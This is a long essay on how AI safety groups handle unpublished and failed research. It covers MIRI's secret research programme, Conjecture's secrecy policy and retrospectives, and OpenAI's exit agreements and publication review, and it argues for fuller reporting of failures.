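In December 2019, MIRI published a fundraising post asking donors for $1 million. In it, Soares reported that progress had been slower than he expected but felt steady. For example, he had noticed that order theory, the mathematics of rankings and comparisons, was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed that so much time had gone into clearing up his own confusions, but he expected exciting results on central alignment problems "reasonably soon". MIRI planned to add about ten more research staff by the end of 2021.

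A reader could not have told from this whether the programme was about to succeed or collapse, and Soares probably could not either. He wrote that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research, so a long wait was consistent with either outcome.

A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. Part of the trouble was that they felt they were moving too slowly, given how hard the problem was and how soon AGI might arrive. Soares did not report that an experiment had refuted the theory or that progress had stopped. Some of the staff left MIRI, some moved to other research, and some stayed to try to rescue the programme.

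MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) put the same news more gently. It reported that MIRI had made less concrete progress than it expected and was scaling the work back, but not that the executive director considered the project a failure.

Whether another group should try something similar depends largely on which of Soares's three possible causes was to blame. If MIRI carried out a sound plan badly, another group might succeed with the same plan. If the theory was wrong, nobody should try it again. If the domain is too hard for now, the theory may be worth returning to later. A researcher who wants to look for an alternative to gradient descent can learn from the announcement that capable people tried for three years and gave up, which is a reason for caution but doesn't show what to do differently.

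MIRI disclosed none of the evidence, the fourth level of the scale. This matters more than usual because the people with access to the evidence could not determine the cause. Programmers often find mistakes in other people's code that its writers have stopped seeing, and a theorist with no attachment to an idea may notice sooner that it cannot work.

### Who paid for it

MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020. Its income that year included $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, $903,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $1.1 million from other contributors. These figures cover the whole organisation, including its public research, workshops and the cost of relocating staff during the pandemic. MIRI described the 2017 programme as its largest focus over the previous few years but did not publish a separate budget for it, so outsiders don't know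 how much MIRI spent on the failed work.

Open Philanthropy's grants over the period show how a major donor dealt with research that it could not easily assess.

| Year | Grant to MIRI | Published reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research agenda |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | A renewal and increase of the 2016 grant |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Same basic pros and cons as before; a committee set the sum |
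| 2020 | $7.7 million over two years | Same basic pros and cons as before; a committee set the sum |

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support* (2017) says that in 2016 the grantmaker was unconvinced by MIRI's approach and had difficulty evaluating the technical quality of its research. These first reservations were not about secrecy, as MIRI's research was then mostly public. Observers attributed the larger grant in 2017 partly to logical induction, a published result that outside experts could examine.

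The 2019 and 2020 grants came after MIRI adopted its secrecy policy. Good Ventures, the foundation that pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, listed alignment research, a summer fellowship, workshops and internships among the activities the 2019 money would support. For both grants, Open Philanthropy wrote that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in earlier write-ups, and that it had set the amount by aggregating committee members' judgements. Those members may have known more about the private research than they could publish. But the public reasoning refers back to assessments of earlier work, so other donors who followed Open Philanthropy's lead could not tell from it whether anyone independent had looked at the new programme.

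MIRI had predicted that secrecy would make fundraising harder. In April 2020, 17 months after explaining the policy, MIRI (2020) announced the largest grant in its history. Together with an earlier grant, it would cover about 60 percent of MIRI's predicted budget for two years. Eight months later, MIRI announced that its main programme had largely failed. It might have raised even more if it had published, but secrecy did not cut it off from its most important funder. This weakens one of the checks on secret research, because a group has less reason to make its work inspectable if donors will pay for work they cannot inspect.

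There is little sign that MIRI exploited this. It said in a fundraising appeal, where an organisation would normally put its best news, that it was disappointed with the 2019 results. It held no formal fundraiser at the end of 2020, and told donors it would make its case when its plans were firmer.

### Accounts from former staff

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, wrote the most detailed inside account of its secrecy. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), she recalls that MIRI became very secretive in 2017, as its leaders came to believe that AGI might be close. Many of her colleagues were working on secret projects that she learned almost nothing about. She and others were told not to ask each other what they were working on, because anyone on a secret project would have to decline to answer, which would reveal that they were on one. An executive was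 supposed to put people with similar projects in touch.

Both of her posts are mainly about a severe mental health crisis she had in 2017. She attributes it partly to the atmosphere at MIRI, an explanation that Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, disputed. Soares replied that he thought she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she remembered them, but that he felt misunderstood in several places and that the two of them had often miscommunicated. According to another account from inside MIRI, the rule about not asking arose because researchers themselves wanted to run closed projects, and the executive had only offered to help anyone who ran into trouble. Nobody in the exchange disputed that some projects were kept secret from colleagues.

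Rules like this are normal in military and intelligence work, where people learn only what they need for their own job. Conjecture, a London AI safety company, later put its own in writing. Such rules limit the damage that one careless or disloyal person can do. But MIRI had only about 11 research staff at the end of 2017, and they were trying to come up with new ideas, which usually requires a lot of conversation. Taylor thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of making progress at a decent pace.

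Her account covers the period before the 2018 policy, and practice may have changed afterwards. One of Soares's five reasons for the policy was that it let researchers share ideas with colleagues first and worry about the danger later, which suggests he wanted more conversation inside MIRI. If the earlier barriers persisted, they would have made a failure report harder to write. A researcher who knew only one part of the programme could not have explained why the whole programme failed, and MIRI would have lost that knowledge when the few people who could explain it left.

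### Can outsiders judge secret research?

In *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), Taylor objects more broadly that MIRI asked a great deal of its staff and donors on the strength of extraordinary claims about the importance of its work, but withheld the information they needed to assess those claims. MIRI said this information was dangerous, but Taylor argues that it also withheld what they needed to judge the danger, so they had to take the leaders' word on both points.

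A group that keeps its research secret may have found something dangerous, or nothing worth publishing. Its members may also have spent years sincerely persuading each other that a dead end is a breakthrough. Intelligence offers little protection against this, because clever people are good at finding reasons to continue. Openness would not have fully solved the problem. The forum writer Larks remarked in a review for donors, *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), that MIRI's work was so technical and abstract that its quality was hard to judge independently. Few outsiders had checked MIRI's research closely even when it was public.

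Taylor points out that secret knowledge can still be tested. In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, mathematicians kept their best methods secret and used them to win public contests. Winning showed that they knew something without revealing what it was. A modern research group could demonstrate what its method can do, let a trusted expert examine it in confidence, or use it to solve a well-known problem.

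Soares mentioned in 2018 that, while working mainly on MIRI's new research, he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling agents problem, which asks how an AI system can justifiably trust a successor that reasons as it does. The problem came from MIRI's public agenda, so outsiders could have judged a solution. He promised a paper soon, "or, at least, eventually". MIRI's 2019 and 2020 updates do not list one among their notable publications.

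MIRI's defenders answered the demand for proof by arguing that donors had given Yudkowsky and his colleagues something like a professor's tenure. They said the group had already shown in public that it understood the alignment problem and had said that it meant to solve it. Universities do not ask tenured professors to justify every project, because they expect good people to produce more with freedom than under supervision. The defenders also argued that if some ideas really are too dangerous to share, someone has to be able to work on them without showing the results to every donor.

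This is a reasonable but limited argument for funding secret research. MIRI had earned its reputation through mathematics and writing, while the 2017 programme depended on software engineering, so the earlier success was only partial evidence that the new work would go well. Tenure also gives researchers freedom to work, but it does not oblige anyone else to accept conclusions that cannot be checked. And it protects researchers from interruption while they are still working on a project, which is no reason to avoid asking what went wrong after they have given it up.

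### Should the work still be secret?

The best reason for silence in 2020 was that many at MIRI, including Soares and other leaders, still had some hope in the theory, and a few people were trying to repair the programme. If the theory was sound and only the execution had failed, publishing the details could have given companies with far more engineers an unfinished but workable method. The usual argument that failures reveal little is weaker here than it is for a tool like sparse autoencoders, because MIRI had been looking for a general alternative to the method behind nearly all modern AI. A general method of optimisation is more likely than most safety research to have other uses.

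That reason for secrecy has since lost force, because MIRI no longer relies on the research it was protecting. MIRI supported the programme on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, then made policy and public communication higher priorities than research because it doubted that technical work would succeed in time. Its senior leaders now hope mainly for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI that is smarter than people.

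MIRI's reason for stopping the research is also in tension with its reason for keeping it secret. It stopped partly because it thought little time was left before AGI. By Soares's reasoning in 2018, an abstract theory can do less harm when less time remains, because companies will have built AGI by other means before anyone turns the theory into a product. In late 2023, the median forecast among MIRI's researchers was that AGI would arrive in nine years, which would now leave about six. These views imply that the hazard is smaller now than it was in 2018.

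There are two fair arguments for keeping the research secret, but they apply mainly to its technical core, and much of what is missing lies outside that core. The first is that a theory that was too slow for 20 researchers might not be too slow for a company with thousands. The second is that short timelines reduce the benefit of publishing, since few safety researchers would now have time to build new foundations for AI, even with MIRI's notes.

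MIRI could say how many people worked on each of its three themes, which themes produced anything, and what convinced Soares and Yudkowsky to stop. It could also say whether the software ran but failed to show what MIRI hoped, or never ran well enough to show anything. None of this would tell a company how to build a new kind of AI. The 2018 policy also allowed MIRI to share results privately with other safety groups, and it may have done so, but that would not help a newcomer or a donor.

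In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a reader suggested that for projects MIRI thought too dangerous to describe, it could still report the hours spent, the type of project, whether the work was still active and any effects it had had. A MIRI employee answered that the organisation did not publish full lists of its outputs and budgets mainly because it wanted the freedom to try unusual things that each had a small chance of working, and that it sought donors willing to support it on those terms. The employee said that MIRI had adopted closed research years earlier for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it did not publish the lists.

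The employee was talking about MIRI's work in general, not the 2017 programme. But the answer is close to one of the reasons Soares gave in 2018, that researchers do better when they do not have to justify their intuitions to a wide audience. MIRI announced the failure when it could have ended the programme quietly, but it also wanted less outside scrutiny and said so from the start. Fear of helping others build dangerous AI may explain why the theory and the code are still private, but not why, six years later, the public still has only a few paragraphs on what went wrong.

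## Conjecture's written secrecy rules, 2022 onward

Conjecture published its secrecy rules in full in July 2022, four months after it began work. Outsiders can therefore work out how a failed project would have become public or stayed inside the company, which they can't do for MIRI.

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture as a for-profit company and raised roughly $10 million, mainly from commercial investors. Most of the founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective that built open language models. Leahy, the chief executive, said the collective's openness had made hazardous ideas hard to contain. Conjecture adopted nondisclosure by default, as MIRI had. Leahy reasoned that nobody can take back a publication, so every release should be deliberate, but he did not want to make publishing as hard as possible.

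### How the rules worked

Conjecture limited the policy to information that could directly speed up progress towards AGI. It explicitly excluded public relations and reputational risks, and promised to extend the policy openly if it wanted to hide anything else. Danger was therefore the only reason for secrecy in the written policy, whereas three of MIRI's five reasons had nothing to do with danger.

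The obvious examples of a hazard were code, techniques or theories for training networks faster. Conjecture also counted the news that it was using, or merely interested in, an already published technique, which is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense.

Every project went into one of three categories.

| Category | Who could know | How a project could leave the category |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | Individuals named on a list | Every project member and the coordinator agree to make it private |
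| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every project member agrees, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves publication |
| Public | Anyone | Conjecture could make it secret again, but assumed that anything already shared was out for good |

Each secret or private project had an access document, which listed the people or groups who knew about it and any facts they could share more widely. To add somebody to a secret project, a member had to tell all the others and give them a chance to object. Leahy, the "infohazard coordinator", had access to every secret and private project. He settled disputes and could veto a newcomer even if the whole team agreed.

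Staff could tell colleagues that they were working on something secret, but nothing more. Ideally, nobody without a need to know would learn how many secret projects there were or who was on them. If a researcher asked at a conference, an employee could acknowledge that Conjecture had projects it did not discuss, but outsiders did not get even the first level of disclosure about any particular project.

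Anyone who leaked deliberately, including a senior leader, would lose their job immediately. Conjecture asked staff and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements repeating the policy. Leahy would decide whether a leak was deliberate, and the people who knew the secret could see how he decided. If Leahy was the suspect, Alfour would judge the case, possibly with outside help. The company promised to be lenient about honest mistakes so that people would report them quickly.

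### The arithmetic of keeping a secret

Conjecture justified these barriers between colleagues with a calculation. If each of 30 people independently has a probability $p$ of keeping every secret, the probability that all of them do is $p^{30}$. The middle column below gives Conjecture's results, and the last column gives the same calculation for a team of five.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | All 30 people do | All 5 people do |
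|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | 21% | 77% |
| 90% | 4% | 59% |

The calculation is crude because it treats a careless remark to a partner the same as handing code to a rival company, and assumes colleagues act independently when they share the same habits and pressures. Even so, a company that tells everyone everything needs implausibly reliable staff, and keeping each secret within a small team helps a great deal.

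### Easy to make secret, hard to release

Anyone at Conjecture could ask for a new project to start as a secret, and the default was to accept. Leahy had to justify any refusal. The company also wanted any new project that "could conceivably lead to capabilities progress" to start as a secret.

Release was much harder because it needed everyone's consent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a secret project fails and each of its six members has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing to publish an account of it. The chance that all six agree is only 53 percent, since $0.9^6 \approx 0.53$. If Leahy is not one of the six and is just as likely to agree, the chance falls to 48 percent. If outside approval is also needed and has an 80 percent chance of being given, the chance falls to 38 percent.

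One person was enough to make the project secret. If each of the same six people had a 10 percent chance of asking for secrecy at the start, there would be a 47 percent chance that at least one of them would ask.

These figures probably overstate how hard release was, because colleagues talk to each other and would often agree that a failure was harmless. Some asymmetry is also justified, because Conjecture could always publish later but could not undo publication, and one team member may notice a danger that the others have missed. Giving everyone a veto would be sensible for a project that had found a faster way to train networks.

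The main obstacle to releasing a failed project is likely to be effort. Somebody would have to get every member to agree, including those who had lost interest, and then find respected outsiders willing to read about work that had failed. Conjecture was still recruiting these outsiders when it published the policy. Its candidates included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who already had a lot to read. The release rules set no deadline for the outsiders to answer and left it unclear whether a member who had quit the company still had a vote.

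Even a brief public statement that a secret project's approach had failed would have required unanimous consent and outside approval. A team could agree in writing that certain facts about the project were safe to share more widely, but those facts then counted as private, not public.

Readers of the policy noticed some of these problems. One pointed out that a secret became harder to release as more people knew it, and considered this a minor bug. Another worried that a coordinator with power over many projects, but little daily contact with them, would slow them all down. A third asked for an update in six months, but recognised that Conjecture might struggle to report on the policy's progress without leaking something.

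Conjecture also wanted employees to be able to keep secrets without losing "social capital" or feeling awkward. This was partly out of kindness, since most of the staff were young immigrants whose social lives revolved around their colleagues, and the company expected secrecy to be a strain on them. It had no similar plan to make releasing information easier.

### What a secret project left behind

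By default, staff were to share information about secret and private projects by word of mouth and keep it out of messages and documents where possible. Written material spreads, often without its author knowing, and an online document's editing history can preserve a deleted secret. Conjecture acknowledged that writing is otherwise the better way to share information.

Projects still left some records, since Conjecture moved existing written material into restricted folders and any software project has code. A team would be least likely to write down why it expected an idea to work, what it argued about and why it stopped. On the four-level scale, some of the evidence could survive without the explanation. Anyone writing a failure report two years later would have code, a list of names and whatever those people remembered.

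The barriers between teams made patterns across projects even harder to see. If three secret projects had failed for the same reason, their members might never have found out, because only Leahy was sure to know about all three.

### An unusually frank retrospective

Four months after publishing the policy, the company released an unusually frank assessment of its own work. Conjecture's *a retrospective after 8 months of work* (2022) went through the company's efforts one by one and concluded that most of them "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

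| Project | What it was | Conjecture's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Polytopes | A proposal to analyse networks by regions in which they behave in a simple, linear way, instead of by single neurons | Negligible practical use so far; too much time spent on polish |
| Simulators | A theory that models like GPT imitate whatever process could have produced the text they are given | Popular, but of little help to experienced researchers; months of work for one main output |
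| Epistemology | Philosophical work on why alignment is hard and how to study it | Mostly described the problem without solving any of it |
| Refine | An incubator for independent researchers, with five participants | Good at introducing people to the field, but did not produce radically new research agendas |

The retrospective reached the second level of disclosure for all four projects and some of the third level. Conjecture had already published much of the work, so outsiders could also examine much of the evidence. Conjecture did not plan to run Refine again in the near future, and promised a separate post-mortem on it the next day.

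The company also admitted that it had polished its work too much, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. It called this "a bad policy" and promised to publish faster, even if some of the results were stupid. The secrecy rules gave reputation no weight, but fear for its reputation had still delayed Conjecture's public research by influencing when it considered a draft ready.

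Conjecture added that interpretability researchers had learned a lot from short experiments they had never published. Neel Nanda strongly agreed in the comments on the Alignment Forum version (Leahy, Black and colleagues, 2022). He described two obstacles to publishing that have nothing to do with dangerous information. He said he had mostly procrastinated on writing up small results, even after setting himself a lower bar for them. He also thought that academics had worse incentives, because a rival who publishes first can make their work much harder to publish.

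Conjecture promised to publish faster but would continue to restrict hazardous information. Readers could not tell how many secret projects there were, or whether "most of our efforts" included them. Because projects close to AI capabilities started as secrets, the public list of failures leaned towards theory, philosophy and training for newcomers. The secret projects may have included several failures or none.

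Soon after the retrospective, Conjecture did publish early results on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), the tool that Kantamneni and colleagues later tested. A former employee recalls in *Intellectual Progress in 2025* (2026) having "helped start the SAE boom" there. The early results led independent researchers to change direction, larger groups took up the method, and some of those groups later published careful evidence of its limits. Had Conjecture classed the idea as secret, it could have spent the same effort on it alone, and nobody else would have learned from the disappointing results.

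### Cognitive emulation

In *Cognitive Emulation*, published in February 2023, Conjecture announced its new main research direction. It had given up on aligning a powerful AI directly, at least for the time being, and wanted to build systems whose limits people could predict. These systems would solve problems by following the steps of human reasoning, so that a user could read how they reached an answer and correct mistakes.

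Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) gave four design constraints. Developers would not keep scaling up to the most intelligent model possible, and would not let AI agents act autonomously. They would split each task into parts and build the most specialised module that could do each one, rather than hand the whole task to one large, opaque model. They would not use gradient descent to produce a complete decision-making system with goals that nobody had chosen. People, ordinary software and sparingly used language models would do the work together.

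This explains fairly clearly what Conjecture wanted to avoid, but not how the company meant to build the system. For example, a language model can write a humanlike explanation without having followed it, and the introduction did not describe how the team would detect this. Readers of the original proposal asked for a concrete research path. One asked whether the system would be competitive with ordinary deep learning and, if not, how it would ever be adopted. In another comment, a reader pointed out that one result on the inner workings of language models held clearly only for very simple, single-layer models, and asked how much progress Conjecture expected.

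A year later, Leahy (2024) wrote in *2 Years* that Conjecture had gone through "many months of dead ends" before cognitive emulation, and that most of what it had tried had not worked. He named interpretability and simulators among the ideas the company had explored, but did not explain what had gone wrong with each. Conjecture was now "all in" on cognitive emulation. It was using fine-tuning, artificial training data and supporting software to make modules that could perform basic steps with perfect accuracy, then combining the modules to perform longer tasks.

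Leahy wrote that a cognitive emulation system would carry out ten simple tasks in order without ever failing. That standard is demanding, but there is a good reason for it, because small error rates compound. If each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a ten-step task succeeds about 90 percent of the time and a 100-step task only about 37 percent. Leahy gave no test results, so readers could not tell whether Conjecture had built such a system or only hoped to.

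Conjecture had a stronger case for secrecy here than most safety groups. A way to make language models complete long tasks without errors would be valuable to every company building autonomous agents, and those companies could ignore the other constraints. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary of his interviews and essays, Leahy warned that people could remove such a system's limits or run it in an open-ended loop.

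Conjecture also had a commercial reason to keep the same details private. Leahy called cognitive emulation "the AI businesses actually want to buy" and reported that the company was already working with its first enterprise customers. The written policy accepted danger as a reason for secrecy and ruled out reputation, but it did not mention trade secrets. A business would withhold even harmless training methods and error rates from competitors.

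### An anonymous critique and Conjecture's reply

In mid-2023, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture. They found its cognitive emulation proposal extremely ambitious, and hard to evaluate because the company was withholding details under its secrecy policy. They noted that Conjecture had not yet answered readers' questions about it. They recommended that the company publish more technical detail unless doing so posed a concrete hazard, in which case it could show the details to a few trusted researchers.

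The critics considered the secrecy rules fairly standard, comparing them to practice at hedge funds and in classified research. But they worried that the rules concentrated power in the chief executive, Leahy, who was the only person able to see everything. Staff might not know that a large part of the company's work existed, so they could not judge its strategy or notice if the company was making AI more dangerous. The critics were unsure how serious this problem was because they did not know how much of the work was secret. They also doubted that the policy would last under commercial pressure, because Leahy or a majority of the owners could overturn it.

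This second point affects failure reports, because an employee on a secret project at Conjecture could discuss its problems only with the other people on the list. In most organisations, an employee who thinks a project is failing can also talk to people on other teams. Leahy had good reason to want accurate information, but failures would also reflect on his strategy.

The critics also thought that most of Conjecture's public research was low quality and that the company published too readily. They said they would have been excited by rigorous negative results, which could save other researchers from dead ends, but had not found the preliminary posts very informative. A researcher who defended the company replied that these posts came from sprints, often about two weeks long, in which the team tried an idea, wrote up what it found and moved on if the idea looked unpromising. The researcher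 argued that publishing early let others criticise work sooner, and that holding the posts to the standard of conference papers would discourage early publication.

Both sides have a point. A rough account of a failed two-week experiment is much better than silence, but readers can't rule an idea out unless they know how hard the team tried. The exchange also shows why a company might prefer to stay silent. Conjecture took some risk with its reputation by releasing rough work, and critics then used that work as evidence against it.

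In its published reply, Conjecture called the critique a hit piece. It agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It believed most of the critique came from confidential discussions with funders in August 2022, which it described as a deeper audit than almost any other safety organisation had undergone. It was willing to publish those discussions if the other participants agreed, and it offered to debate its strategy with anyone. The critics answered that more than 90 percent of their material came from public information and their own impressions.

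In its reply to critics, Conjecture complained that they had not engaged with its current direction, cognitive emulation. The reply gave no further information about that work and did not address the criticism of Leahy's role as coordinator. The critics said there was too little public information to engage with.

If the confidential audit was as thorough as Conjecture believed, it suggests that secret research can still be scrutinized. But the audit took place in August 2022, when the ideas behind cognitive emulation were only beginning to form, so the funders could not have assessed the agenda that Conjecture spent the next two years developing.

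### The end of Conjecture

*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) presented Conjecture's plan for 2025 and beyond under a new name, "cognitive software". The plan borrowed written specifications, separate modules and testing from ordinary software engineering.

The company did not last long enough to carry it out. According to his Wikipedia article, Connor Leahy announced in a March 2026 retrospective that Conjecture was closing and that he was joining ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a summary that draws on a retrospective by Leahy, reports that Conjecture ended after a 2025 product pivot, which it treats as an example of how funding constraints and commercial competition can redirect safety research. The summary includes no technical results from cognitive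 emulation.

No detailed public account of how well cognitive emulation worked seems to have appeared by December 2026. It is unclear whether the research failed. Conjecture may have run out of money while the modules were improving, or it may have struggled to find customers because the modules never became reliable enough. These explanations have opposite implications for anyone considering trying the idea again. MIRI told the public much less about what it was building, but it did announce that its programme had largely failed.

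The policy offers little help now because its release procedure assumes a functioning company, with a coordinator, project teams and a panel of outside reviewers. The staff have dispersed, and much of the reasoning behind any secret project may never have been written down. Former employees who signed the nondisclosure agreements may also be unsure what they can reveal and whom to ask.

Conjecture no longer has a product to protect, so the commercial reason for silence has largely gone. Publishing may still be dangerous if the team found a method that made language models much more reliable, but otherwise the danger is small. Leahy could publish the modules' error rates on the longest tasks Conjecture tried, and other researchers would learn how far short the approach fell without learning how to build it.

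## OpenAI: exit agreements and publication review

OpenAI is far larger than MIRI or Conjecture, and hundreds of its former employees now work elsewhere in the technology industry. An account of a failed safety project could come from the company or from a former employee. Publication review limits what current staff can release, and contracts limit what people can say after they leave. The exit agreement caused a scandal in May 2024, but it probably kept fewer failures out of the record than the ordinary confidentiality agreement, which drew much less attention.

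### The exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise not to criticise it for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement would break it (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Piper wrote that this was likely worth millions of dollars.

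The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* reproduces the main clauses of the exit agreements. Employees agreed to keep the terms confidential "now and forever" and not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". If they broke either promise, they were liable for all damages OpenAI might incur. The post traces such agreements back to at least 2017, but a former employee said in the comments that the threat to equity applied only to people who left after 2019. More than 500 people may have signed.

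It is unclear whether the agreement prohibited a sober account of a failed experiment. One signatory, who went on to work at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had assumed that it allowed reasonable, factual criticism. The signatory later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable. But few researchers would want to risk their savings on whether a court would find a statement such as "our managers starved the project" derogatory.

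Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, refused to sign the exit agreement. His refusal put nearly $2 million of equity at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reporting in a statement reproduced in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision but should have.

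On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company would remove these clauses from its exit paperwork and release former employees from them, unless the clause was mutual. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, apologised for the distress caused.

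In emails to former employees, OpenAI told some that it did not intend to enforce the exit agreement at all, but for others it lifted only the bans on criticism and soliciting. One former employee who wanted to announce being released asked the company for permission first, because the promise not to mention the agreement still seemed to apply. Only five people had publicly reported being released when *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* appeared. It proposed that everyone free to speak say so, which would make the silence of the others more informative.

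### What a departing researcher could write

OpenAI did not lift the separate duty to keep its information confidential. The signatory at METR listed this duty first among the things that discourage criticism of AI companies, because it ruled out criticism based on what a person had seen inside. In the signatory's view, the ban on disparagement mattered only for criticism based on public information. The signatory also mentioned many researchers' wish to be seen as neutral experts, and informal pressure, such as a company becoming less willing to collaborate or making life harder for a critic's former colleagues.

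The table below shows how these rules apply to a safety researcher who left OpenAI after a project failed. In this example, the researcher signed the old agreement and OpenAI later lifted the ban on criticism.

| What the researcher might write | Before the release | After the release |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral summary of a failure that OpenAI had already published | Yes | Yes |
| Criticism of managers over that failure, using only public facts | No | Yes |
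| The fact that an unpublished project existed, that it failed, or why | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| The unpublished project's code, data or logs | Only with permission | Only with permission |
| The fact that OpenAI had asked for a promise of silence | No | Depends on the wording of the release |
| New experiments, done elsewhere from public information, showing that the idea fails | Yes, if the write-up did not disparage OpenAI | Yes |

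The release therefore changed nothing for an unpublished failure at any of the four levels of disclosure. Its main benefit was to let people argue about failures that were already public. In June 2024, after OpenAI had announced the release, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

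The results of a failed experiment can be a trade secret. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, the model for California's statute, says that research proving a process will not work can be valuable to a competitor. A researcher therefore can't assume that a result is free to share just because the company that obtained it has no use for it.

In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) restated its position that confidentiality agreements bar current and former employees from revealing trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, citing the technology's implications for national security. That is a strong reason to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), but a weak reason to withhold a finding that an interpretability tool did no better than logistic regression.

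The last row of the table is the best option for a researcher who can't get permission, but somebody has to pay to repeat the failed work. By the earlier illustrative calculation, that costs several times as much as writing up the original result.

### Conflicting accounts of publication review

Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI after just over a year, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (July 2025) that he thought the company did more safety work than its critics supposed. He said the work mostly addressed practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm, help with biological weapons, and hidden instructions that hijack a model. He added that most of it was unpublished and that OpenAI should do more to release it.

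Leo Gao, a safety researcher at OpenAI, answered that the company publishes most of its research on extreme risks, and that the unpublished work usually concerns practical risks. Both accounts can be true. If 90 percent of OpenAI's safety work dealt with practical risks, and the company published 20 percent of that work and 70 percent of the rest, it would publish most of its research on extreme risks but only a quarter of its safety work overall. These figures are invented, but Gao did say that OpenAI does little research on extreme risks.

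Gao and Steven Adler, a former colleague, disagreed more directly. Gao had never met pushback when publishing work that drew attention to extreme risks, while Adler had met it on several projects. Gao then acknowledged that he was unusually willing to ignore incentives and had probably been lucky. People he trusted had given him reason to think that OpenAI had blocked some researchers from publishing on these risks. Both accept that this probably happened, but neither knows how often.

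*On closed-door AI safety research* adds testimony from an unnamed former policy researcher at OpenAI, who recalled that approval had come to require more steps over several years and that it was "much harder" to publish a problem without a solution. The remark was about policy papers, and technical papers may have been easier to publish. But a report that a safety method failed usually describes a problem without a solution. If reviewers applied the same standard to such reports, they would hold back a paper about a failure until the team found a remedy, which it might never do.

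Incentives may matter more than refusals to approve publication. Gao guessed that OpenAI publishes little of its practical safety work because it values putting things into products much more than writing papers. If so, an engineer whose safety filter fails is rewarded for building a better one, and the failure can go unreported without anyone forbidding a report. Similarly, nobody forbade researchers from reporting the null results that were never written up in the survey experiments Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits tracked.

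Another commenter in the same discussion, apparently someone at OpenAI, said that people there see it as an advantage when safety work also improves capabilities. Such work is commercially valuable, which gives the company a reason to keep it private.

None of these current or former employees said that OpenAI had blocked a paper because it endangered the public. Some of the practical work could still be dangerous to publish. For example, a detailed account of how a filter for biological weapons questions failed could help somebody get past it while the model is in use. It would do much less harm once the company had retired the model and the filter, but no one has described a rule at OpenAI for revisiting old decisions. The testimony describes case-by-case approval, whereas Google DeepMind has a six-month embargo on some papers.

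### Miles Brundage and the economists

Miles Brundage resigned in October 2024 after six years at OpenAI, where he had led policy research and then a team that advised on the company's readiness for AGI. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that the company had become so prominent, and reviewed its output from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics that mattered to him. He thought some publishing constraints were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's rules, but he wrote that the constraints had "become too much" for him.

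His moderate tone makes the complaint more credible, but the complaint was one of several reasons he left. He also wanted to be less biased, and to be seen that way, and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at OpenAI. He could not say which reason mattered most. He thought outsiders were better placed to do some kinds of policy research, but that this was less often true of technical safety work, so his departure is stronger evidence about policy papers than about failed experiments.

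A year later a dispute broke out over OpenAI's economic research. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarised a WIRED report that the company had become more guarded about publishing unfavourable findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. At least two employees had reportedly quit over it. One of them, Tom Cunningham, wrote in an internal message that the economic research team was in effect acting as OpenAI's advocacy arm. The team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the executive in charge of global affairs, who is known for managing political crises.

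eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes a reply in which OpenAI said its economic research covers both the benefits of AI and the disruption it may cause. The team had recently reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. That finding may be sound, and publishing it doesn't prove that OpenAI suppressed a less welcome one. To find out whether it did, an outsider would need a list of every study the team had begun.

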